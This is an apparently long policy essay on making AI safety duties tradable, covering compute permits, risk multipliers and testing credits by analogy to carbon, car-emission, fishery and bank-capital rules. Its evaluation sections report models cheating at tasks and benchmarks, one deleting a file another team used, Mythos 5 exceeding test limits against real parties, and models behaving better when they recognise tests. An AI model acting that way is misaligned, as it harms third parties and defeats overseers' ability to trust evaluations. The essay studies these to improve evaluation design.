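RECLAIM also broke down during California's electricity crisis. Power stations ran harder and needed more permits, and the permit price rose from about $2,000 per ton in January 2000 to more than $120,000 in March 2001. The regulator removed 14 power producers from the market, charged them $15,000 for each excess ton, and ordered them to install the best available pollution controls. The equivalent for AI might be a race to release a new kind of model, in which every developer wants credits and nobody has any to spare.

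California's carbon market, which opened in 2013, raised a different worry, that trading could increase local pollution in some neighbourhoods. Carbon dioxide doesn't directly harm people nearby, but the chimneys that emit it also emit soot and nitrogen oxides. Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity*, found that 52% of regulated facilities emitted more greenhouse gas in the three years after trading began than in the two years before. Neighbourhoods where emissions rose were poorer and had more people of colour than those where emissions fell. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of trading from that of a growing economy.

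In *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020) compared regulated plants with unregulated ones. They estimated that California's carbon market cut the regulated plants' emissions of greenhouse gases and three local pollutants by 3–9% a year between 2012 and 2017. They also estimated that it narrowed the pollution gap between disadvantaged and other areas by 6–10% a year, although the gap widened in a few parts of Los Angeles County. Their main sample covered only 5% of the state's reported greenhouse-gas emissions, because they left out plants also subject to other climate rules.

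Critics disputed the choice of comparison plants. *Environmental Justice Options in California's Cap-and-Trade Program* (Roedner Sutter and Fowlie, 2025) reports that Michael Ash and Manuel Pastor repeated the analysis with different comparison plants and found smaller reductions: 3.2% a year for greenhouse gases and none for nitrogen oxides. The scheme was still politically contested in January 2026, when campaigners attacked the state for keeping a part of it that they say discourages cuts (Mulkern, 2026, *Environmental justice groups assail overhaul of California carbon market*).

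Roedner Sutter and Fowlie also show that a traded unit can track local harm only loosely. Between 2013 and 2020, about 30% of the state's facilities cut their greenhouse gas emissions but emitted more sulphur dioxide. A market in AI evaluations could have the same trouble if developers ran more tests that earned credits and fewer that found problems.

These markets seem to have created few hot spots. Total emissions fell so much that most neighbourhoods gained, though some gained less than others. The largest polluters also tended to make the largest cuts (Fowlie and colleagues; Hernandez-Cortes and Meng), probably because they had more cheap ways to cut. This resembles the case in which the more hazardous firm is the seller and trading does little or no harm.

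It's hard to know whether AI would follow the same pattern. The developers with the largest safety teams also build some of the most capable models, so the likely sellers may well be the more hazardous firms. But a firm may also need to buy credits because its models are hard to control or its safeguards are poor, in which case trading would shift risk to the more hazardous firms. The harm from an AI hot spot might also occur far away, since a catastrophe caused by B could hurt people who live near A.

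### When progress in one place loosens the rules in another

Trading can also undo improvements that another law requires. In the 2000s, 14 American states with 37% of the car market planned to adopt California's limits on greenhouse gases per mile, which were stricter than the federal fuel-economy standard.

If a carmaker must average 300 grams of CO2 per mile nationally and sells 40% of its cars in states that now require 270, it can let the cars it sells elsewhere average 320, because 0.4 × 270 + 0.6 × 320 = 300. The national average doesn't change, so the state limit achieves nothing for the climate. Economists call this *leakage*.

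Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2012), in *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations*, simulated the effect on the whole car market and found that leakage roughly doubled the cost of each ton avoided. In a 2009 version, Goulder and colleagues put the leakage at 70–80% of the emissions saved by new cars in the 14 states. In another 2009 draft, *Impacts of State-Level Limits on Greenhouse Gases per Mile*, about two thirds of the leakage came from the federal standard, and the rest came from drivers who kept their old cars longer because new ones cost more. These were forecasts, and the federal government soon tightened its own standards to match California's.

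According to the same draft, trading between carmakers could worsen leakage, because a carmaker that already beats the federal standard can then sell credit for any further improvement to one whose cars burn more fuel.

AI safety credits could do the same. Suppose a federal law requires 10 units each from A and B and lets them trade, so that A does 15 and B does 5. California then orders A to do 18. A now has 8 credits to sell, and since it must do the work anyway, it will take whatever price B offers. B cuts its own work to 2 units. If work protects only the firm that does it, California's stricter requirement raises total risk from 2.49% to 3.35%. The federal law could prevent this by giving no credits for work that another law already requires.

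Lawrence Goulder and Robert Stavins found that such problems can usually be avoided if the federal policy sets a price on emissions or doesn't let manufacturers average across states. With a price, B still pays for every unit it falls short, no matter how much A does.

Bonus credits cause a related problem by raising the total emissions allowed. American greenhouse-gas standards once counted each electric car as zero emissions and, for some years, as more than one car. Suppose a maker sells 100 cars under an average limit of 250 grams per mile, so together they may emit 25,000 grams per mile. If it replaces one petrol car with an electric car that counts as two, the fleet counts as 101 cars and the other 99 may emit 25,250 grams per mile. Over 195,000 miles per car, the extra 250 grams per mile comes to about 49 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

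*Alternative Fuel Vehicle Adoption Increases Fleet Gasoline Consumption and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Jenn, Azevedo and Michalek, 2016) estimates that each additional electric or other alternative-fuel car raised American emissions by 0 to 60 tons. In 2019 Jenn and colleagues found that state mandates for electric cars raised emissions further by increasing the number of cars that earned the federal bonus. These estimates assume that the federal standard binds and leave out the longer-term benefit of making electric cars cheaper.

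A regulator might want to offer similar bonuses for promising kinds of AI safety work. If each unit of some new method earned two credits, A could do 5 extra units and sell the resulting 10 credits to B, which could then stop work altogether. Total work would fall from 20 units to 15. The regulator could offset this by raising the overall requirement, but it would have to predict how many bonus credits developers would earn.

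### Developers and countries outside the rule

Leakage would matter most if it moved dangerous work to developers that no safety rule covers. Customers might switch to a cheaper model from abroad, engineers might leave for a company with fewer restrictions, or users might download a model and run it themselves. Even a small shift could cancel the benefit of a good scheme. In the case where the firms share all their work, trading and a higher requirement cut total risk by 0.38 percentage points. An outside developer would cancel that reduction if it became 0.4 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe because work had moved to it from A and B.

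Trading might reduce this kind of leakage by making compliance cheaper, since a firm that saves money on its duties has less reason to leave. California also gives free carbon allowances to industries that might otherwise move out of the state. Roedner Sutter and Fowlie explain that firms receive more of these allowances the more they produce, so the scheme works like a subsidy for production in California. A country that did the same for AI would give developers a subsidy for training more models, which might be the activity it wanted to limit.

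Rules can instead apply wherever a product is sold. A car maker couldn't escape the state limits by moving its factory, because the limits applied to cars registered in the state. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign companies that offer their models in the Union. But this approach protects people less well from AI models than from cars, because a dangerous model could cause harm in Europe without being on sale there.

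Published safety methods can also spread across borders, and they reduce risk wherever developers adopt them. Work that protects only A's models doesn't reduce the risk from a foreign developer's models.

A scheme could also let B pay for safety work at developers the rule doesn't cover. California's carbon market does this with offsets, which let firms meet a small part of their obligation by paying for emissions cuts in activities outside the cap. Suppose C is an unregulated developer that has the same 4% hazard and does no safety work. If A and B do 10 units each, the total risk from all three firms is 5.91%. If B instead does 5 units and pays C to do 5, B's chance of catastrophe rises from 1% to 2%, but C's falls from 4% to 2%, so total risk drops to 4.92%.

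Five units do far more good at C than at A because C has done no safety work yet. But the regulator would have to check that work at a foreign company it has no authority over, and C could make money by staying unsafe until somebody paid it to improve.

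## Tradable permits for computing power

Computing power has the most detailed proposals of any quantity that a law could make tradable. Three appeared in 2026. One is meant to make training safer, another to save energy and help small companies, and the third to slow the whole industry until researchers know how to control AI that is smarter than people.

### Permits weighted by risk

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap on the total computing power used for "high-stakes" training runs. A regulator would identify these runs by their size and by signs of what the model can do, and developers would need tradable permits for them. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the cap. Money from permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

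The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on how safe it is. Independent evaluations of its safeguards and of the risk of misuse would set a multiplier:

permits needed = computing power × risk multiplier.

Suppose a permit costs $20 million and a developer plans a run of 50 units. With a multiplier of 1.2, the developer needs 60 permits, which cost $1.2 billion. If better safeguards lower the multiplier to 1, the developer saves $200 million, so it would spend up to that much on the safeguards. The multiplier also acts as a trading ratio, because a permit covers half as much computing when a developer with a multiplier of 1 sells it to one with a multiplier of 2.

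The cap therefore limits weighted computing power, not the actual amount. If there are 1,000 permits and the average multiplier is 1, developers can use 1,000 units. If the average falls to 0.8, they can use 1,250. This increase is reasonable if their models have become safer, but it also happens if the evaluators have become more lenient.

### Allowances for running models

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable allowances for inference, the computing a model does when it answers customers. Bornstein and Bedi worry about AI's energy use and the advantage that large companies get from owning more chips. They exclude training because they fear that capping it would harm research. They estimate that OpenAI's inference takes about 10²⁷ operations a year, roughly as many as it takes to train a leading model.

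Each company would receive free allowances according to the formula

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*.

Here *O* is the company's output, measured in operations, *B* is a benchmark for the energy that one operation should take, and *C* is an "assistance factor". This factor is normally 1, but a government could raise it for a company that uses clean energy or lower it for one that broke the rules. A company that uses energy *E* per operation can run *A*/*E* operations. If *O* is 100 and *B* and *C* are both 1, a company with *E* = 0.8 can run 125 operations, so it could run 100 and sell the allowances for the other 25. A company with *E* = 1.25 can run only 80 and must buy allowances for the other 20.

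Bornstein and Bedi prove two results about how much computing a company would choose. In their model, a company that uses *x* operations has an error of *x*^(−*k*), so more computing makes its answers better, and pays *a* per operation. It chooses *x* to make the sum of error and cost as small as possible, which gives

*x** = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

With trading, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for *b*. The best choice becomes

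*x** = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)),

and the company sells whatever it has left over, or buys what it lacks. Since *b* is positive, the second amount is always smaller. If *k* is 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.01, the company cuts its computing from 10 operations to 7.1.

The proof takes the price *b* as given, but a market has to produce that price. Suppose all companies are identical and each receives allowances for 10 operations. At a price of 0.01, every company wants to sell 2.9 and nobody wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and everyone goes back to using 10. The price stays at 0.01 only if the government issues allowances for 7.1 operations per company. The reduction therefore comes from the number of allowances, which the formula doesn't hold constant. If every company doubles its output, the government issues twice as many. This makes the scheme closer to baseline-and-credit than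 to cap-and-trade, despite its name.

Tying allowances to output also gives companies a reason to compute more. Suppose the benchmark is 10% below a company's own energy use, and the government measures output as a two-year average. An extra operation uses one operation's worth of allowances today and earns the company 0.9 of that amount over the next two years. Ignoring interest, the company effectively pays only a tenth of the permit price. In the example, it would use 9.5 operations instead of 7.1, so most of the reduction disappears.

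The scheme could still save energy, because a company gains by using less energy per operation. It would do little for safety, because the formula rewards efficient companies whether or not they are careful. A developer could also train any model without an allowance and use it freely in its own research.

### A growing cap on chips and robots

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a long scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Countries keep AI-run industry in special economic zones and cap their production of chips and robots. Governments auction permits for this production, and companies can then trade the permits. The auction revenue pays for a "Citizen's Dividend".

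Summaries differ on how tight the cap is. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, write that trading holds growth to one doubling a year. They may mean economic growth, since the economy roughly doubles each year in the scenario. A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes the scenario as letting production of computing power and robots grow fourfold each year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By then a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

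At that price, 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion, about enough to pay every American the 2032 dividend of $45,000. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat the scheme as equivalent to a tax on chips and robots that funds a basic income. They add that companies would find the scheme harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because they must buy the permits before they build anything. This advantage comes from the auction and would remain even if companies could not resell their permits.

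The cap is surprisingly loose as a safety measure. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes a supplement to the scenario in which the stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040. The stock would therefore grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Meanwhile the deal holds back AI software. If the deal collapsed, developers could run that software on far more chips. By the scenario's estimate, ten times as much computing power would make AI improve itself about five times faster. A collapse in 2033 would then make progress 25 times faster than if there had never been a deal, and a collapse in 2040 would make it about 600 times faster.

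The scenario's remedy is for each country to build its new data centres where its rival could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy its rival's data centres, since it would lose its own too. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building more data centres is wise only if fast growth brings large benefits and both inspection and destruction are reliable. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first, which would need a much tighter cap.

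| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a permit | Computing power for high-stakes training runs | Energy for running models for customers | Building chips and robots |
| Main aim | Safer training | Less energy use, more competition | Slower progress, shared wealth |
| First allocation | Auction | Free, in proportion to output | Auction |
| Is there a fixed total? | Yes, in risk-weighted units | No | Yes, but it can grow fourfold a year |

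### Easy to count, hard to tie to danger

Computing power is an attractive unit for permits mainly because it is physical. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, as Christoph points out, whereas any measure of a model's abilities involves judgement. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Monitoring equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

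Chips in home computers are harder to track. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that Plan A might extend cap-and-trade to them if production seemed likely to roughly double. Alternatively, manufacturers could redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

Counting chips also avoids some of the questions that come up when counting training operations, such as whether to include the computing used to produce synthetic training data. Each chip counts once, whatever it does. But the number of chips tracks danger even less closely, because a chip that runs a customer-service chatbot needs the same permit as one that trains a model to find security flaws.

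Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". The same amount of computing can train a weather model or a model that helps design pathogens, and two developers with equally large models may protect them very differently. Models also tend to do better when they use more computing on each answer, which a permit for training doesn't cover. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use computing power as a first filter to pick out models that need closer study, and should not rely on it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. A permit price depends more heavily on computing power as a measure than a filter does, because it charges for every unit as though each one did harm.

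Any boundary also gives developers a reason to stay outside it. They might split their work into smaller runs, which Christoph lists among the unsolved design problems. They might also move it to another country, and Bornstein and Bedi would make allowances free largely to prevent this.

### How better algorithms loosen a cap

Unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, a unit of computing power might become more harmful as training methods improve, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

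At that rate, a constant cap would allow the equivalent of 2.8 times as much computing after one year and 23 times as much after three. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to cut the cap by about 65% every year.

The regulator would also have to guess how fast algorithms will improve. If the halving time fell from eight months to four, a constant cap would allow the equivalent of 8 times as much computing after one year, and a cap that shrank by 65% over that year would still allow 2.8 times as much.

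A permit price might speed up this progress, because developers that find ways to use fewer operations need fewer permits. Bornstein and Bedi offer the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what scarcity can achieve. American export controls limited its access to the best chips, and it developed methods that let it match leading models at a fraction of their cost. Such methods help if the aim is to save energy, but they weaken a cap meant to limit dangerous capabilities, because developers can then reach those capabilities with fewer permits, and developers outside the cap can copy the methods. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a very tight cap could also slow them down. It's unclear which effect would be larger.

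Under Plan A, companies must publish their algorithms, and the countries in the deal, rather than the permit market, decide which ones are too dangerous to use.

### What banks did with risk weights

Christoph compares risk-weighted permits to the capital rules for banks. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, so that shareholders take losses before depositors do. Riskier loans require more of this money. Shareholders' money is an expensive source of funding, so a bank gains when its loans look safe.

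From 2007, German banks could use their own statistical models to rate that risk. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared individual loans made under the new system with similar loans made under the old one. The loans under the new system had lower risk weights, but borrowers defaulted on them more often. A 2016 version of the paper found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Banks that had more to gain from underreporting risk underreported it more.

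AI developers would have plenty to gain from lower ratings. In the earlier example, with 50 units of computing and permits at $20 million, each reduction of 0.1 in the multiplier saves a developer $100 million. Christoph's plan has one important advantage over the German system, which is that outsiders would do the rating, but how much this helps depends on how good and how independent they are. The German economists could check the banks' ratings against thousands of defaults. An AI regulator would have no such record, and might not find out that ratings were too low until something went badly wrong.

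Bank regulators agreed in 2017 that a bank's own models could not reduce its capital requirement below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. An AI regulator could similarly set a minimum multiplier. That would limit the damage from bad ratings, but a developer at the minimum would get no further reduction for more safety work.

High multipliers have a different weakness, because a rich developer can afford the extra permits. If evaluators gave a model a multiplier of 3, the developer would need $3 billion of permits for its 50-unit run. It might well pay that for a model it expected to lead the market. Only a prohibition will stop the run if the model is too dangerous to train at all.

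### How much Europe's carbon market achieved

Christoph's main evidence that caps work is the roughly 47% fall in emissions under the EU carbon market since it opened in 2005. But subsidies for wind and solar power, cheaper gas and a deep recession also cut emissions in those years. Studies that try to separate out the market's effect find that it caused a much smaller drop.

In *The Joint Impact of the European Union Emissions Trading System on Carbon Emissions and Economic Performance* (2023), Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans compared regulated plants in four countries with similar unregulated ones and estimated that the EU's carbon market cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Jonathan Colmer and colleagues estimated a reduction of 14–16% for French manufacturers and found no sign that the firms produced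 less or moved the pollution elsewhere. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020) studied whole sectors and estimated that the market prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions from 2008 to 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total.

These effects are worthwhile, especially since allowances were cheap for most of that time. Prices rose steeply after 2017, so the effects may have grown since. But these studies all compare firms in the scheme with firms outside it, so they measure the combined effect of the cap, the price and trading, and can't show how much trading contributed.

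A trading system also does not guarantee a strict cap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Beyond Cap and Trade* notes that such systems now cover about a quarter of the world's emissions, but steep cuts have not followed.

### What trading adds to a cap

The cap limits the total computing power developers can use, and trading determines how it is divided among them. Suppose six developers each receive permits for 20 units. None of them can train a model with more than 20 units if trading is banned, but if it is allowed, one developer could buy the other five's permits and use all 120 units in a single training run.

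Trading could raise the risk even if everyone obeys the cap, because one developer could buy enough permits for a larger training run. This would make no difference if danger depended only on total computing, but it probably depends heavily on the most capable model, which the largest run is likely to produce. A regulator could separately limit the size of any single run, or the number of permits one developer may hold, but either limit would give up some of the savings from trading.

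Those savings could be large. Trading moves computing power to the developers that can do the most with it, and lets new companies enter the market by buying permits, whereas fixed quotas based on past use would exclude them. The government can also use the permit price to see what the cap is costing.

Trading directly helps safety only when permits are weighted by risk, so that riskier developers need more of them for the same amount of computing. If permits cost $20 million each, a unit of computing costs $16 million for a developer with a risk multiplier of 0.8 and $32 million for one with a multiplier of 1.6, so the safer developer can outbid the riskier one. A government could create the same cost difference without trading by charging a fee that varies with risk.

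### Can a share of a cap end a race?

A better reason to want permits is that they might stop developers from rushing. A developer that takes two more months to test a model may lose ground to a rival that doesn't. Fishing crews once faced similar pressure to rush, and tradable quotas helped reduce it.

Many fisheries used to limit only the total catch. Any licensed boat could fish until the fleet reached the limit, so each crew tried to catch as much as possible before the season closed. Crews overloaded their boats and went out in storms. Under a system called catch shares, each boat or owner instead gets a fixed share of the total catch and can usually sell that share.

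*The Effect of Rights-Based Fisheries Management on Risk Taking and Fishing Safety* (2016), by Lisa Pfeiffer and Trevor Gratz, examines how catch shares affected safety in a fishery on the American West Coast. High winds made a fisherman 31% less likely to go out during the race to fish, and 82% less likely under catch shares. The new system cut the average yearly rate of fishing on very windy days by 79%.

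Catch shares reduced racing in other fisheries too. In *Catch Shares Slow the Race to Fish* (2017), Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith compared 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar ones that didn't. They found strong evidence that catch shares lengthened the seasons, as one would expect if boats had stopped racing.

But the guaranteed shares did more than the trading to slow the race for fish. A crew guaranteed 10 tonnes has little reason to go out in a storm, even if it can't sell its quota, because it can catch the fish next week. Trading mainly lets some owners sell their quota and leave, so that fewer boats catch the same amount of fish at lower cost.

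The result depends on a tonne of fish being worth about as much next week as today. In AI, much of the profit may go to whichever developer releases first. Suppose two developers hold equal permits, and the first to release a new kind of model will earn $10 billion and the second $4 billion. If skipping two months of tests raises a developer's chance of being first from 50% to 65%, it gains 0.15 × $6 billion = $900 million on average. Its permits are as secure as any fishing quota, but they don't reduce that gain.

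Permits could also ease the competition to build the most data centres. Developers buy chips partly because their rivals do, and under a cap they could not use extra chips without permits. But allowing developers to trade permits may undermine this benefit. A fisherman loses nothing when one neighbour sells quota to another, but a developer falls behind when a rival buys permits from a third company. It then has to bid for permits too, so the competition for chips becomes a competition for permits. Non-tradable shares would end the competition more reliably.

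A tight enough cap could also put the next big advance years away for everyone, so two months of testing would matter less. But developers would still compete to find better algorithms. Kokotajlo has suggested a more direct limit that would need no trading. Developers would have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

Plan A removes the incentive to race by requiring companies to publish their research, because a company gains little from rushing to discover a method that it must share with its rivals. *Plan A by AI 2040* supports the idea but warns that secret projects could use everyone else's published methods without revealing their own. Forethought adds that a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week with so much computing power in the world, and that a government that suspected another of trying would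 be tempted to go first. Permits would not deter either government from trying.

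## Tradable duties to evaluate and audit models

Testing a model reveals more about its dangers than counting the operations used to train it. An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding security flaws, or how it behaves, such as whether it cheats at its tasks. An audit also examines the company, for instance whether staff follow its safety plan. A law could require a certain number of evaluations or audits, but much of this work is useful only for the model or company examined.

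### What an evaluation establishes

An evaluation result holds for one version of one model, with the tools and safeguards it had during the test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how much models differ. One of its tests measures how often models cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which a model that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The last two figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

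| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Suppose OpenAI tested Astra a second time so that SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, could skip testing Grok. OpenAI would probably find again that Astra cheats in about 0.8% of runs, and nobody would learn that Grok cheats in half of its runs. Google could not even substitute a test of one of its own models for a test of another.

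A new version of the same model may also behave differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried an updated version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview about a month after the original launch. The updated version completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The Decoder reports 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The difference could be luck with so few attempts, but the updated version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

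The safeguards in place during a test matter as much as the model version tested. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in July 2026 AISI was testing models' hacking skills with internet access on and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. These runs show what Mythos 5 may do without its usual protections, but they are poor evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour.

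A model that passes every test run may still misbehave in use. If it misbehaves in a share *r* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For *r* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%, so a tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. Even at a rate below that, a model that handles a million tasks a day could misbehave hundreds of times a day. The calculation also assumes that real tasks resemble the test.

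### When a good score means little

Models may behave better in a test because they recognise it as one. AISI and Anthropic each replayed the July scenario in a simulation and found that newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5. AISI (2026) also found that the newer models more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they knew it was a test. Either could produce the same improvement in test scores, but only better training would make the models safer in use.

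Newer models don't always show more test awareness. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested unprompted less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. But models may notice a test without mentioning it. In later work, AISI found that every model it tried could reliably tell AISI's test scenarios from real use when asked.

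Bad behaviour in a test is therefore more informative than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of a problem even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

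Tests of ability have a related weakness, because models cheat on them too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of all passes, although an earlier American government audit of a similar benchmark had found it in 0.3% of records. If credits were based on such results, their number could depend heavily on how carefully someone had checked the records for cheating.

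In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal it. AISI reviews the evaluation records by hand before publishing its results, and warns that faster releases could leave too little time for this. A market that paid for each completed evaluation would add to that time pressure.

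### Which parts of the duty could move

A law could still let developers trade some testing work if it separated that work from each developer's duty to know its own models.

| Part of the duty | Could another developer do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one's own models | No | The results hold only for those models |
| Fixing the problems that tests find | No | Only the developer can retrain the model or change its safeguards |
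| Reporting incidents | No | The developer has the records and must respond |
| Lending evaluators to a public testing body | Yes | The body can assign them to whatever most needs testing |
| Building tests for general use | Yes | Many developers can run the same test |
| Testing open-weight models that nobody else tests | Yes | Anyone can download and run these models |

Open-weight models are probably the best place to start. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a rival can test the model without access to the developer's secrets, and a second tester can repeat the work. These models also need outside testing. InternetUA notes that most public safety data come from the developers themselves, and that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating in Gray Swan's test. But developers can't recall weights that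 people have already downloaded, so a test may come too late to do more than warn users and governments.

Shared tests could benefit more developers, but it is harder to award credit for them fairly. A developer has an incentive to build tests that its own models pass and its rivals' models fail. It also knows the answers, which could end up in its training data. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent that. A public body could do the same, and could refuse to count a developer's scores on tests it built.

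Limiting trade to shared work can preserve most of the saving. Suppose firms A and B each owe 10 units, where a unit is a month of an evaluation team's work, with 6 months reserved for the firm's own models and 4 for shared work. B can then buy at most 4 credits and must still spend 6 months testing its own models. In the original example, moving the first 4 units from B to A produced $48 million of the $50 million saving. Applying that figure here assumes that the same team does both kinds of work, so that doing more of either raises the cost of the other.

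### How a testing credit might work

Some parts of a market in shared testing already exist or have been proposed. AISI tests many companies' models, and Christoph's plan for computing permits would use independent evaluations to set how many permits a developer needs.

A public body such as AISI issues the credits. Each year it publishes a list of jobs and the number of credits each will earn. Testing whether a popular open-weight model can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons might earn one credit, and building a new test might earn three. The list leaves out models that others have already tested well, so that developers earn credits for additional work.

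Developer A claims a job before starting it and registers the tests it will run, so that it can't run twenty and report only the ten with the most convenient results. A earns the same credits whatever it finds, because it would have a reason to miss problems if the body awarded credits only for clean results, and a reason to report trivial ones if the body awarded credits for each problem.

A then hands over its complete records, including failed runs. The body picks a second evaluator at random to repeat a sample of the tests. If the second evaluator confirms the results, the body issues a credit with a serial number and enters it in a public register. When B buys the credit and uses it to meet its duty, the body cancels it so that nobody can use it again.

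If B doesn't use the credit within a year, it lapses. The test result may stay useful for longer because the published weights don't change, although better tools could let people do more with the same model. For a new test, the body could issue one of the three credits on delivery and the other two a year later if the test still distinguishes safer models from more dangerous ones, so a test that every model passes would earn less.

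Lending evaluators requires a simpler unit, such as a month of one qualified person's time. Months are easy to count, but A would be tempted to send its weakest evaluators, so the body would need the right to reject them.

### Why nobody complains about a worthless credit

A developer buys a credit only to satisfy the regulator, and a worthless credit does this as well as a good one until somebody exposes it. The buyer has met its duty, so unlike someone who buys a faulty car, it has little reason to complain. The seller has been paid, and the people who bear the extra risk took no part in the sale and probably don't know about it.

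The American market for renewable-fuel credits shows that companies can sell credits for work they never did. Refiners and importers must hand in a credit for each gallon of renewable fuel they owe, and renewable-fuel producers generate the credits. Around 2010 and 2011, three companies sold about 140 million credits for biodiesel they had never made. One of them, Clean Green Fuel in Maryland, sold more than 32 million for about $9 million, and its owner went to prison for fraud.

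The EPA made the buyers replace the invalid credits, even if they had acted in good faith. This gives buyers a reason to investigate credits before paying for them, but also a reason to hope that nobody else investigates the credits they already own. In 2014 the EPA added a voluntary scheme in which independent auditors check credits, and buyers get some protection if a checked credit turns out to be invalid.

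Even without fraud, credits can also represent less than their face value. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), by Benedict Probst and colleagues, combined studies covering almost a billion tonnes of carbon credits and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real cuts in emissions. The share was 68% for destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas, 25% for preventing deforestation and 11% for cleaner cooking stoves. The paper found no statistically significant cuts from wind farms or improved management of American forests. Some projects would have gone ahead without the payment, and others measured their savings against an unrealistic baseline.

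If testing credits were no better than that, B could skip 4 months of shared work and the public would get less than three weeks of additional work. The share of work that is additional could be higher if the public body chose the jobs itself, since the people running carbon projects usually propose them. But developers would still have an incentive to claim credits for jobs they had planned to do anyway.

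Fines alone may not prevent fraud. Suppose an honest test costs A $12 million, a fake one costs $1 million and the credit sells for $15 million. Faking the test saves $11 million. If the regulator catches one fake in ten and makes A refund the $15 million, the fine must exceed $95 million to make faking less profitable than honest testing, because 0.1 × ($15 million + $95 million) = $11 million. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum under California's frontier law, the regulator would have to catch more than two thirds of fakes.

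For open-weight models, it might be feasible to check A's results by rerunning a sample of its tests. If A invented a fifth of its results, a random sample of 20 would include at least one invented result 99% of the time. The checker might not recognise it, since a model doesn't give the same answer every time, but repeating each test several times would help. It would be much harder to check how well A's staff had searched for a new kind of danger, because a careless search and a careful one can both find nothing.

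### Who should choose the checker

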